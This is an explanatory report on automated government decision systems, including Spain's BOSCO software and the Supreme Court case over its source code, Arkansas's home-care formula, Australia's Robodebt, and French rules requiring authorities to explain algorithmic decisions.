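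Ofqual had recognised part of this problem when it refused to predict each pupil's grade from her own earlier results, partly because these are too weak a guide to one person and partly because doing so "might be considered akin to profiling". But the model it chose limited her grade by other people's results. Ofqual argued that the rankings brought in her teachers' judgement of her. That judgement did affect her place in the class, but it could not increase the number of A grades available. Like the Dutch nitrogen model, the formula was reasonably suited to totals, such as keeping national results stable and estimating how many A grades a large school would get, but much less suited to deciding which grade one pupil deserved.

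Unfairness to individuals therefore explains the model's failure better than late publication does. Publishing the model earlier could not have fixed it, but might have made the government face the problem while it still had time to look for an alternative. By 13 August, universities were already using the grades to make decisions, and the only available replacement was the teachers' estimates, which Ofqual had rejected as too generous.

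## Spain's electricity discount software and access to source code

The rules for Spain's electricity discount were public and fairly precise, but applicants suspected that the government's software, BOSCO, applied them wrongly. The English pupils of 2020, by contrast, objected to the formula and had little to contest because the calculation was correct. Civio, a Madrid foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018, and in 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release it.

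### How BOSCO decides

The discount, known as the *bono social*, lowers the electricity bills of poorer households. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) gives the rates as 35% for vulnerable consumers and 50% for severely vulnerable ones. Qué!'s *Bono social eléctrico* (2026) reports higher current rates of 42.5% and 57.5%, which apply until 31 December 2026.

A household can qualify for the discount if its income is below a limit, which rises with the number of members and with circumstances such as disability, single parenthood or gender violence. Some groups qualify at any income, including large families, pensioners on the minimum retirement or permanent-incapacity pension, and people who receive the state's minimum living income. BOSCO, a rule-based system in use since November 2017, checks applicants against these conditions.

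Applicants apply to an electricity company, which has five working days from receiving a complete application to enter the household's details on the ministry's website. BOSCO then checks official records, such as those of the tax agency and social security. Within another five working days, the company receives one of three results: the applicant meets the requirements, the applicant does not meet them, or the check was impossible. The company must follow this result and pass it on to the applicant.

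The electricity company sees only BOSCO's result because it does not need to know a customer's income or whether she is a victim of violence. That protects her privacy, but it also means the company cannot tell her why she failed, and the ministry gives her no other way to find out. She can complain to the consumer protection services. No official reviews the result before it reaches her, and in November 2024 the Spanish data protection agency classified BOSCO's output as an automated individual decision.

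### A widow's refusal

Civio noticed in 2018 that the application process confused people. With the competition regulator, it built a simpler online eligibility calculator, which has helped more than 300,000 people, according to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019). The calculator and BOSCO were both meant to apply the same public rules, so if the calculator found someone eligible and BOSCO refused them, one of the two was wrong. Dozens of refused applicants called Civio.

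One of them was a retired widow who had applied on the ground of low income. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by a European free-software campaign group, describes her case. With invented figures, it runs like this:

1. The income limit is €900 a month and the widow receives €950. The electricity company enters her details.
2. BOSCO compares the two figures, and she fails the income test.
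3. Under the decree, the check should not end there, because some pensioners qualify at any income. She is one of them, so the correct result is that she meets the requirements.
4. BOSCO rejects her automatically. The company tells her that she does not qualify, without a reason.

She would probably guess, correctly, that her income was too high, and give up. To complain effectively, she would have to know that another condition applied to her and that the software had missed it.

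According to FSFE, she was entitled to the discount because she was both retired and widowed. The judgment's summary of the decree mentions minimum retirement pensions but not widowhood, so her retirement pension presumably qualified her. Whoever programmed BOSCO had to decide whether a person who also draws a widow's pension is still "on the minimum", and a reader of the conditions cannot know what they decided.

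Civio also found that BOSCO required a declaration of consent from large families, although the rules did not. Nobody has established how many people lost the discount through such errors. FSFE reports that about 1.5 million beneficiaries were approved after everyone had to reapply by the end of 2018, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. In 2019 Civio counted 1.1 million beneficiaries out of 5.5 million eligible people. Both gaps include people who never applied, and Civio blamed the complicated procedure as well as the software. In September 2026, CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico* still found that more than half of entitled households did not receive the discount.

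### From the first request to the Supreme Court

On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, the source code then in use and any other document that explained how the software worked. The ministry did not answer, which Spanish law treats as a refusal. Civio then complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which reviews such refusals.

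The ministry now objected to releasing anything. It argued that source code was not "information" within the meaning of the Transparency Act, and that releasing even the specification could endanger national and public security. In February 2019 the council rejected the security objection because the ministry had barely argued for it, and gave the ministry ten working days to release everything except the code. The council accepted that copyright protected the code.

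Civio received two documents. The "functional analysis" describes what the program does and how, and the "test cases" set out typical applicants and the program's response to each. From these documents Civio learnt that BOSCO was turning down eligible people, and it worked with the authorities to reduce the problem. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* makes both documents available for anyone to check. Disclosing the documents took the ministry little effort, since they already existed, and allowed Civio to find errors without the source code.

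Civio went to court to get the code in June 2019. A central administrative court in Madrid dismissed the claim in December 2021. It reasoned that an authority, not a program, makes the decision, so a refused applicant can always contest the outcome under the decree. It thought the two documents explained well enough how BOSCO worked. It also believed that when the software cannot complete a check, someone asks the applicant for papers. Under the ministerial order quoted in the 2025 judgment, the company instead rejects the application, though in that case it gives a reason.

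The National Court confirmed the dismissal in April 2024 and made Civio pay the costs of the appeal. It relied on a report by the head of the IT department responsible for BOSCO. He warned that an attacker who studied the code might find a "zero-day" flaw, one that nobody else knows about. The ministry's staff would struggle to detect the attack because neither they nor the makers of their security software would know what to look for. The attacker could then read or alter records on income, disability and gender violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) is somewhat scornful of the cryptocurrency warning, but the risk to victims' records is serious.

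In other cases that year, the transparency council changed its view on access to algorithms. It later withdrew as a defendant, so the State alone opposed Civio before the Tribunal Supremo. The court agreed in November 2024 to hear the appeal and ruled on 11 September 2025.

### Copyright and security in the balance

The Transparency Act lets authorities limit access to protect interests such as intellectual property and public security. Any limit must be justified and proportionate, and the authority must consider whether a stronger interest favours disclosure. The Tribunal Supremo interprets the limits narrowly and requires the competing interests to be weighed in each case. Civio lost its procedural argument that the judges should consider only copyright, the ground that the council had accepted in 2019. The judges allowed the State to defend the refusal on other grounds too, so a person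 who defeats one reason for secrecy may face a new one in court.

The State argued that copyright protected BOSCO like any other computer program, and that anyone who obtained the code could copy it without a licence. Civio answered that the code translated the decree into the rule that governed each applicant, and that Spanish copyright does not cover official rules and decisions. The judges agreed with the State on this point, holding that BOSCO is a tool for checking legal conditions and not a legal act. Civio accepted at the hearing that copyright applied.

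The judges then asked what harm disclosure would do. Copyright rewards authors and lets them recover their investment, but the administration had written this program itself because the energy rules required one, and it had no market to lose. The judges suggested that the ministry could reduce the remaining risk of copying by prohibiting distribution or other uses, or by having Civio promise in writing to limit its use of the code or keep it confidential.

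The judges weighed the slight harm to the State against the public interest in checking the code. The discount protects vulnerable people, and one mistake in an automatic program affects everyone in the same situation. BOSCO gives no reasons for a refusal, so the judges considered the reasons to lie in the parameters written into the code. They added that Spain had no independent authority to check that such programs worked properly.

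The judges could not reopen the finding that disclosure would increase the risk of attack, since the appeal covered only questions of law. But they found that the National Court had treated this risk as enough to justify refusal, without weighing it against anything else. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had reported that publishing source code makes the weaknesses of any application more severe. The judges replied that if this were enough to refuse access, no one could ever obtain the source code of any public program.

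The judges also pointed out that the code contains no applicants' data, and that outside readers may find weaknesses before attackers do. The government had already published the code of its contact-tracing app, Radar Covid. The State had also called BOSCO merely auxiliary, and the judges reasoned that a breach of such a limited program would have limited effects.

This answer works well against a general objection. It is less convincing for BOSCO, which connects to sensitive records, and the judges did not examine whether publishing the code would reveal a weakness in the program. In effect, they expected the State to describe a specific danger, which seems fair because the State, unlike Civio, could inspect the code.

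The State's best remaining argument was that Civio already had the functional description. The judges held that the description was not enough in this case, because nobody could use it to check "exactly and in detail" whether the software's instructions followed the law.

### What the ruling left open

The court's order concerns only BOSCO. More generally, the judgment states that transparency about automated systems "may require, on occasion, access to their source code", especially when the systems decide on social rights. This is more cautious than Civio's claim, on the day of its victory, that the ruling applied to any algorithm or program of a public body that affects citizens. Lower courts will have to work out how far the reasoning extends to other systems, and several features of the case made it easy to decide in Civio's favour.

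The State wrote and owned BOSCO. If a company had supplied the program and sold it to other authorities, it would have a commercial interest of the kind that copyright protects, and that interest might outweigh the case for disclosure. Secrecy may also be justified for a risk score that tax inspectors use to choose whom to audit, because the Transparency Act protects inspection work. The judges dismissed that ground in BOSCO's case only because the National Court had given no reasoning for it. In a fraud case, an authority could argue that publication would teach people how to avoid a check. That argument would be weak for BOSCO because the conditions it applies are already public.

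The court also left undecided whether national security can justify secrecy. According to Civio, the court rejected that argument, but the judges weighed public security, which is a separate ground in the Act. They also did not have to decide whether an authority may release only part of a program. Civio had asked, as a fallback, for the lines of code that determine eligibility, so that it could compare them with the decree. Such a release could leave out the parts that connect BOSCO to tax and social security records, where the danger of attack is probably greatest.

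The Act allows anyone to ask for information without giving a reason, but the judges gave weight to Civio's role as a watchdog. They also applied a test from the European Court of Human Rights in which one factor is whether the person or group requesting the information is a watchdog. Someone refused the discount, or a curious programmer, would have the same right to ask but perhaps a weaker claim when the court weighs the interests.

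The ruling changes little for the widow directly. It does not reopen refused claims or oblige the ministry to give applicants reasons, although the judges noted that the lack of reasons hampers complaints. She still has to show the consumer services that she meets the conditions. If someone found an error in the code that matched her case, she could explain why the refusal was wrong and ask for the same correction as everyone else affected. However, the error would have to be in the version that ran on the day of her refusal. Civio had asked for the code in use in 2018, and the court's order does not specify a version.

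The judgment has no binding force outside Spain. FSFE contrasts it with a Dutch case in which a volunteer asked for the source code of Debat Direct, the app that streams debates from the Dutch House of Representatives, and lost. That app is not used to decide anyone's rights, so the Dutch result is consistent with the Spanish court's reasoning. France has had a law on access to public source code since 2016.

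### Whether the government complied

According to Civio's management report for 2025, the ministry had still not handed over the code at the end of that year, and the foundation made enforcement a goal for 2026. So nobody outside the government had yet examined the program, and the victory in the Tribunal Supremo had not led to the discovery of any new errors. The delay was not unusual. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that the central government had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level.

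Other authorities have continued to oppose disclosure since the ruling. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports on a dispute in Galicia over an AI system that matches unemployed people with jobs. Civio has appealed to the regional high court for access to the model. The regional government and the regional transparency commission argue that publication would deprive them of their "return on investment", and they cite unspecified security problems.

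Galicia's vague security claim closely resembles the one that failed in the BOSCO case. Its investment argument is also weak if the region paid for the system to provide a public service, but would be stronger if a company held the rights. Unlike the energy ministry, Galicia can argue that a job suggestion is not a legal entitlement. The high court's decision may show whether the BOSCO ruling applies to systems that influence people's chances without granting or refusing a right.

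The city of Madrid's anti-fraud office took a more neutral position. Its report, Ayuntamiento de Madrid (2025), calls the judgment especially relevant but says lawyers have taken different positions on access to source code.

### What a reader could learn from the code

Two programs can apply the same conditions and reach different decisions. For example, two simplified versions of BOSCO could both have an income limit and an exception for pensioners on the minimum. The first refuses anyone above the limit and then accepts the remaining pensioners. The second accepts pensioners on the minimum and then checks everyone else's income. A summary of the conditions would be the same for both, but the first would refuse a widow on the minimum pension whose income is above the limit, and the second would accept her. The code would show the order of the steps, what the program does when a record is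 missing, whether an income exactly at the limit passes, and whether the programmers have added a condition of their own, such as requiring consent from large families.

A good specification can also reveal some of this, as Civio found in 2019, but it records what the designers intended, and the program may do something else. Test cases are closer to the program's behaviour, although they cover only the situations the testers thought of. Someone who forgot about retired widows when writing the program could easily forget them again when writing the tests.

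The ministry could also let outsiders run BOSCO on invented applicants, much as drug companies obtained a working copy of NICE's spreadsheet. If eligibility depended on ten yes-or-no conditions, a computer could quickly try all 1,024 combinations and compare each result with the decree. Outsiders could do this without reading the code, and the copy need not connect to any real database. Testing would find wrong results more reliably than reading the code, though the code would still help find the cause. For a rule-based system like BOSCO, releasing a test copy and the decision rules might give the public most of the benefit of releasing the whole program, at less risk.

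Neither method would catch wrong data. If the tax agency's record shows income that the widow no longer has, a program with no errors will still refuse her. The source code does not contain the individual explanation she needs, which would give her own figures and the condition she failed.

One competent reader of source code can help thousands of people, as with the Dutch nitrogen model. The code can therefore be useful to the public even though few can read it, which some people dispute. Almost no one who applies for the discount could do anything with the files, but Civio had the skills to build its own calculator and understood the conditions well enough to spot mistakes in the specification. Other public programs may find no such reader, because publishing the files does not make anyone interested enough to spend weeks on them.

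The cost of getting the code was a greater obstacle than the difficulty of reading it. Civio needed a lawyer for more than six years of litigation in three courts, and the Tribunal Supremo left each side to pay its own costs. The State spent public money on the litigation and on expert reports about the danger of disclosing the code. An applicant who was refused the discount could not have fought a case this long over an electricity bill.

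## Benefits cut by formula in Arkansas and Australia

People who were denied Spain's electricity discount could at least check BOSCO's result against a published decree. Disabled people in Arkansas whose home care was cut in 2016 had little to check against, because a scoring formula had set their hours and the nurses who visited them could not explain it. In Australia, hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money based on a one-line calculation that the notices did not include.

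### A formula in place of the nurse's judgement

US states run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, with federal money and under federal rules. In Arkansas it pays for attendants who help disabled people with tasks such as dressing and bathing, so they can live at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person, judged how much help they needed and set their weekly hours.

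According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the department introduced a standard questionnaire called ArPath in 2013, at first only to decide who qualified for care. In January 2016 it merged two older programmes into one, ARChoices. The department says the federal Medicaid agency had approved the merger on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool to allocate hours of care, so the state combined the questionnaire with a method called Resource Utilization Groups.

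Under the new method a nurse still visited, but only to fill in the questionnaire. The software used about 60 of the answers, such as those about weight loss or ventilator use, to sort the person into a group with a fixed number of hours. A nurse who thought the number too low could not raise it.

Low-income people with severe physical disabilities sued the state, alleging that the switch to a formula had cut their hours of help by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

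The state could reasonably argue that a formula removes differences between nurses, who may give different hours to people with the same needs, just as some English teachers in 2020 estimated grades more generously than others. But a patient can tell a nurse that she cannot get out of bed alone, and the nurse can reconsider. With the formula, patients had to identify a wrong answer in the questionnaire or a wrong step in the calculation, and they could not see the calculation.

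### The errors that came out in court

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, went to federal court in 2016, arguing that the state had not properly told people about the new method. According to Lecher's article, De Liban questioned Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who had helped design the scoring system, and asked him to work out the group of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, himself from her questionnaire. After a break, the state's lawyer told the court that there had been a mistake and the state would restore Jacobs's hours.

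The software company that had installed the system was using a version of the formula that failed to account for diabetes. The programmers had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, usually by lowering their hours. De Liban told the judge that nobody at the agency had caught the diabetes error until his clients sued, after hundreds of hours of work and thousands of dollars.

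Someone who knew the formula found the first error by recalculating the result from one person's answers. Jacobs could not have done this herself. The agency could have done it for a sample of patients at any time with a few days' work. The British government recommends this kind of ordinary verification for its own models.

Verification would not have found every fault. De Liban kept a list of cases in which the formula worked as designed and still gave an absurd result. In one, an assessor recorded no foot problems for a patient because the patient was an amputee. The answer was literally true and the program read it correctly, but it made the patient appear to need less help. Only someone who compared the hours of care with the patient's life would notice this, and the nurse no longer had that task under the new method.

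### What the Arkansas courts decided

On 26 January 2017 seven patients sued in a state court. The judge, Wendell Griffen, ordered the agency to temporarily stop applying the formula to them, and in November the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order. On 14 May 2018 Griffen barred the agency from using the formula until it had properly adopted the rules. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that he did so because the agency had not given the public adequate notice before adopting them. His ruling did not rest on the diabetes and cerebral palsy errors or on how many hours anyone needed.

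The agency could therefore bring the formula back by following the correct procedure, and it tried to do so within days. Legislators approved an emergency rule the same week. The following week, Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reported that Griffen had found the agency in contempt of court. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed that finding in April 2019 because the emergency rule had not violated the order's express terms, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented. He thought the agency had got round the order by going to the legislature, and had not shown that it ever asked the federal authorities about another method.

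By then an official at the federal Medicaid agency had written that "the State may not use nurse discretion" to allocate hours, in an email filed in court and quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The agency had thus ruled out the obvious alternative to the formula, which a judge had forbidden. This helps to explain the haste of Arkansas officials, but it does not excuse their original failure to give public notice.

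Although the ruling was only procedural, it meant the agency had to put the rules before the public and the legislature to adopt them properly. Disabled people testified that their hours were no longer enough, and two legislative committees recommended against approval. A subcommittee let the rules through, but its chairman, Kim Hammer, said this was not the system legislators wanted for disabled people (the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*). The state replaced the scoring system at the start of 2019.

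A patient who wins an individual appeal gets her own hours back, but the formula still applies to everyone else. The seven plaintiffs stopped its use across the whole programme without having to prove it inaccurate, which would have required expert witnesses on home care as well as software. Syrett found the same pattern in disputes over drug funding, where claimants won on procedural grounds but lost on the evidence.

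The Houston school district rated teachers by how far their pupils' test results had risen compared with a statistical expectation, and used the ratings to decide whom to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a program called EVAAS, which it kept as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recompute them. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score alone, because it would have to rerun the analysis for everyone, at great expense and with possible changes to all the other scores. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let the teachers' union go to trial on its claim that the district had denied teachers due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away something such as a job. Smith held that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. He rejected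 the union's other main argument, that the ratings were too irrational to be lawful. He also saw no need to force SAS to publish its program, since the district could stop basing dismissals on a secret calculation. The case was settled that October before it reached trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that they could not check.

### A year's pay divided by 26

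Company secrecy was not an obstacle in the Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt, which the Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019. Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so that the money arrives when they have little else. The tax office instead records the total each employer paid over a stated period, which the employer may give as the whole financial year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software spread the year's pay evenly over the fortnights, subtracted what the person had reported for each one, and treated any excess as undeclared income unless the person proved otherwise.

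Suppose a woman earns A$1,300 in each of 10 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 16 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no earnings. The software divides her annual pay of A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight. She now appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 16 fortnights on benefit, a total of A$8,000 that she actually earned while she was working.

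The size of her supposed debt depends on how benefit falls as income rises. Under a simplified rule, she can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. Earning A$500 would reduce her benefit by A$200 a fortnight, so the supposed overpayment over 16 fortnights is A$3,200. The department also added a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$3,520, although she owes nothing.

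The result also depends on the period that her employer gave the tax office:

| Period stated by the employer | Pay assigned to each fortnight in that period | Fortnights on benefit affected | Supposed overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 fortnights she worked | A$1,300 | 0 | A$0 |
| Half the year (13 fortnights) | A$1,000 | 3 | A$1,350 |
| The whole year (26 fortnights) | A$500 | 16 | A$3,200 |

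She does the same work for the same pay and is equally honest in all three rows. The debt comes from how someone in a payroll office filled in a form she has never seen.

Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount in every fortnight of the stated period. Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University analysed data that the government gave to a later inquiry. He found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, and that many received benefits for only part of a year, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

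The department had compared the two sets of figures for years before Robodebt. Officials manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply exact figures. Officers used averages only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. The comparison was suitable for choosing which files to examine, but Robodebt used it as proof of a debt, much as British rail officials used a model for setting payments to decide the size of a loan. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, about the number of files it had once reviewed in a year.

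### Who had to prove what

Robodebt required people to establish that they did not owe money, whereas officials previously had to establish the debt. The royal commission that investigated the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described this change in its overview, which is reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

The woman in the example would have received a letter asking her to go online and explain a discrepancy. The letter gave no telephone number for the division that sent it, because the designers wanted to push people to the website. If she had moved house since she stopped receiving benefits, she might never have seen it. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. If she did not reply, the software would have averaged her pay.

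She could also reply honestly and be no better off. The website showed the employer's name and the sum of A$13,000 and asked whether this was right. She would confirm it because it was correct, and the software would then average the sum without having warned her. By late January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

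To stop this she needed payslips, sometimes from five years earlier, though the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and some former employees did not want to tell an old boss that they had been on benefit. If she could not produce the payslips, the department deducted the debt from any current benefit, passed it to debt collectors or took her tax refund, without an official looking at the case first. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts or notifying people of them.

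The notices did not explain how the department had calculated the sum. Two sentences would have been enough: "We divided A$13,000 by 26. We assumed that you earned A$500 in each of the 16 fortnights for which you claimed benefit." Anyone who had been out of work for those fortnights would have seen the mistake at once. Printing each person's figures would have added almost nothing to the department's software costs, but the department would have faced many more objections.

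### Why individual corrections did not stop the scheme

Critics worked out the method within months. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister that averaging produced incorrect debts. Newspapers reported many plainly mistaken debts, and one report concerned a young man's suicide. The government answered that nothing in the system had changed.

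In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but their advice was still secret. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said the scheme needed no new legislation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017. He eventually obtained the 2014 advice, along with a false explanation that the department had since changed the design. That April he reported that the scheme's business rules captured the requirements of the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

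In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because key admissions they made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

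People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they had the confidence and could make sense of the papers. Several won. Tribunal members ruled that an average alone cannot prove what someone earned in a given fortnight, which undermined the basis of the whole scheme. The department recalculated those people's debts as directed but went on averaging everyone else's pay. It did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal. The first-level decisions were unpublished, so later appellants could not cite them. barnoldlaw reproduces the commission's criticism that the law required officials to have due regard to such rulings when they applied policy.

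The department tried the same method in the Federal Court when Masterton sued in 2019, recalculating her debt as nil in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But a second claimant, Amato, had also sued, and in September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged pay could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November it announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged pay alone.

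The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* cites the commission's estimate that the scheme instead cost the state a net A$565 million. The people affected settled a class action in November 2020, and a second settlement in 2025 added A$475 million. In September 2026 parliament passed a short law on how to treat those payments, which OPAX lists as the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

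### What the royal commission recommended

Holmes delivered the report in July 2023. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations. The one that deals most directly with software, 17.1, is that the government consider legislation for a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Where agencies automate decisions, the people affected should have a clear path to review, and departmental websites should state that automation is in use and explain in plain language how it works. Agencies should also make their business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them.

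These measures would have helped with some of Robodebt's faults. An expert who read the business rules before the first letter went out would have found the division by 26 in minutes. But the woman with 10 fortnights of work needed her own figures, which a general description on a website would not have given her. Expert access would also not have been enough once the scheme was running, because the experts were already objecting and the government ignored them.

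Other recommendations address that second problem. Any proposal that goes to Cabinet should come with the legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. Public servants should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman. The tribunal's successor should publish first-level social security rulings that contain important conclusions of law, and officials should bring such rulings to the attention of senior staff. In this case, these ordinary administrative duties might have helped more than access to the algorithm.

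Recommendation 17.2 asks the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The AIIA (2025), an association of Australian technology firms, argued that audits could achieve the government's aim without a requirement to publish algorithms. It proposed that agencies disclose their general methods and report their error rates every year. Robodebt is a reason not to rely on audits alone. The Ombudsman's inquiry was in effect an audit, and it went wrong because he depended on the department for information. Publishing the rules lets people outside government check the auditor too. Still, an accurate error rate would have alarmed readers who could never have followed the business rules.

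### What Australia has legislated

The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, at least in principle. It left out of that count a recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. The recommendation on automation was only to "consider" legislation, so accepting it did not commit the government to legislate.

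By early December 2026 parliament had not passed the general framework. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, spoke to 46 stakeholders and received over 40 submissions (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2024). It had told respondents that the rules might be new laws or only guidelines (*Use of Automated decision-making by government*). In July 2026 the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities, but in *AI Consumer safety priorities* it still promises only to "develop" it. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, spoke of a clear code of practice for the whole public service (Shepparton News).

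Some narrower changes have become law. A new tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024, and it must publish decisions that contain significant conclusions of law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considers that the government has carried out the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Under a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, federal agencies and larger companies must, from 10 December 2026, state in their privacy policies which kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people, and which kinds of decisions the software makes. This covers part of the plain-language recommendation. It does not give people a right to see the calculation in their own case and, like the AI transparency statements that Australian agencies publish, it does not open the business rules to experts.

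Criticism of averaging by Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, had prompted the department to seek outside legal advice in 2018. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he examines whether the reforms would prevent a repeat. He concludes that they protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes. He also sees some promise in them against faults that affect whole groups, though this is untested.

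Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, wrote in April 2026 that nothing had changed since the commission called for legislation, while the government was introducing new tools in aged care and disability support that left people little power to override the computer (*Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, 2026). Her claim that nothing had changed overlooks the narrower laws, but the tools she describes raise the same problem as the one in Arkansas. In August, parliament passed a bill on the national disability insurance scheme amid a dispute over how much of the scheme the government meant to automate (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore?*, 2026).

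Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require federal agencies to assess the risks before automating a decision, give the people affected a meaningful explanation, and ensure that a human can override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit the systems. The bill goes further than anything the government has proposed. OPAX listed it at the second reading stage in the lower house on the day it was introduced. Private members' bills in Australia seldom become law without the government's support.

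## The right to an explanation in French and European Union law

In October 2016, France passed a law similar to the one Australia's royal commission recommended in 2023. The Law for a Digital Republic requires French authorities to tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them and to explain the calculation on request. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, and its AI Act followed in 2024.

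### What French authorities must disclose

Any decision about an individual that rests on algorithmic processing has to carry an "explicit notice". The Premier ministre's *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) requires the notice to give the purpose of the processing and to remind the person of her right to obtain its rules and main features. Etalab (2020), the French government's open-data office, lists what the authority owes her if she asks:

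- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and their sources
- its parameters and their weights, applied to her situation
- the operations it carried out

In an invented example, a town allocates nursery places by points. Families get 10 points if both parents work, 5 for each child already at the nursery and 1 for each month on the waiting list. This year the last place goes to a family with 24 points. A mother with two children at the nursery, who has waited six months, is refused a place and asks for the details. The town replies that the software ranked the applications and a committee accepted the ranking. The software took the parents' employment status from her form and the number of siblings from the nursery's records. It gave her 10 points for work, 5 for siblings and 6 for waiting, for a total of 21, and offered places from the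 top of the list down.

She can now see that the records contain only one of her two older children, and that the missing 5 points would have taken her to 26. She could not have learned this from the published rules, but the third item on Etalab's list requires the town to apply the weights to her case.

The committee's involvement does not release the town from these duties. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* that French law requires the detailed information even where a system only contributes to an official's decision. The duties also cover decisions about companies and associations, according to data.gouv.fr's government guide *Les algorithmes publics*.

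Authorities must also publish online the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. Bodies with 50 or fewer full-time staff and local authorities with 3,500 or fewer inhabitants are exempt. data.gouv.fr's *Fiche pratique : l'inventaire des principaux traitements algorithmiques* treats the publication duty as a duty to draw up an inventory, which is probably most of the work for a large town that has bought its software from many suppliers. A small town that is exempt must still give the mother her notice and explanation.

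Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision without the notice has been void. The government proposed this sanction in April 2018, in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018). It does not apply to decisions in which an official takes part, such as the committee's, although those must carry the notice too. An authority whose decision is void can take the same decision again with the notice attached. The threat of the sanction is enough to make authorities add a line of text to their letters, but it does much less to improve the explanations they send to people who request them.

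### Self-learning systems and the Constitutional Council

The same 2018 bill allowed French authorities to take fully automated decisions much more widely than before. The Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation before it takes effect, approved this on 12 June 2018 but attached conditions. An authority must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it applied the algorithm to her case. It therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

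If the town replaced its points system with a program that learned each night from the previous day's applications, the program that refused the mother on Tuesday would be using different weights by Wednesday. The town could not use it as the sole basis for refusing her unless it had checked and approved Tuesday's version. A program that learned its weights once from old cases could be allowed as the sole basis if officials then tested it, kept its weights fixed for the year, and could explain its results.

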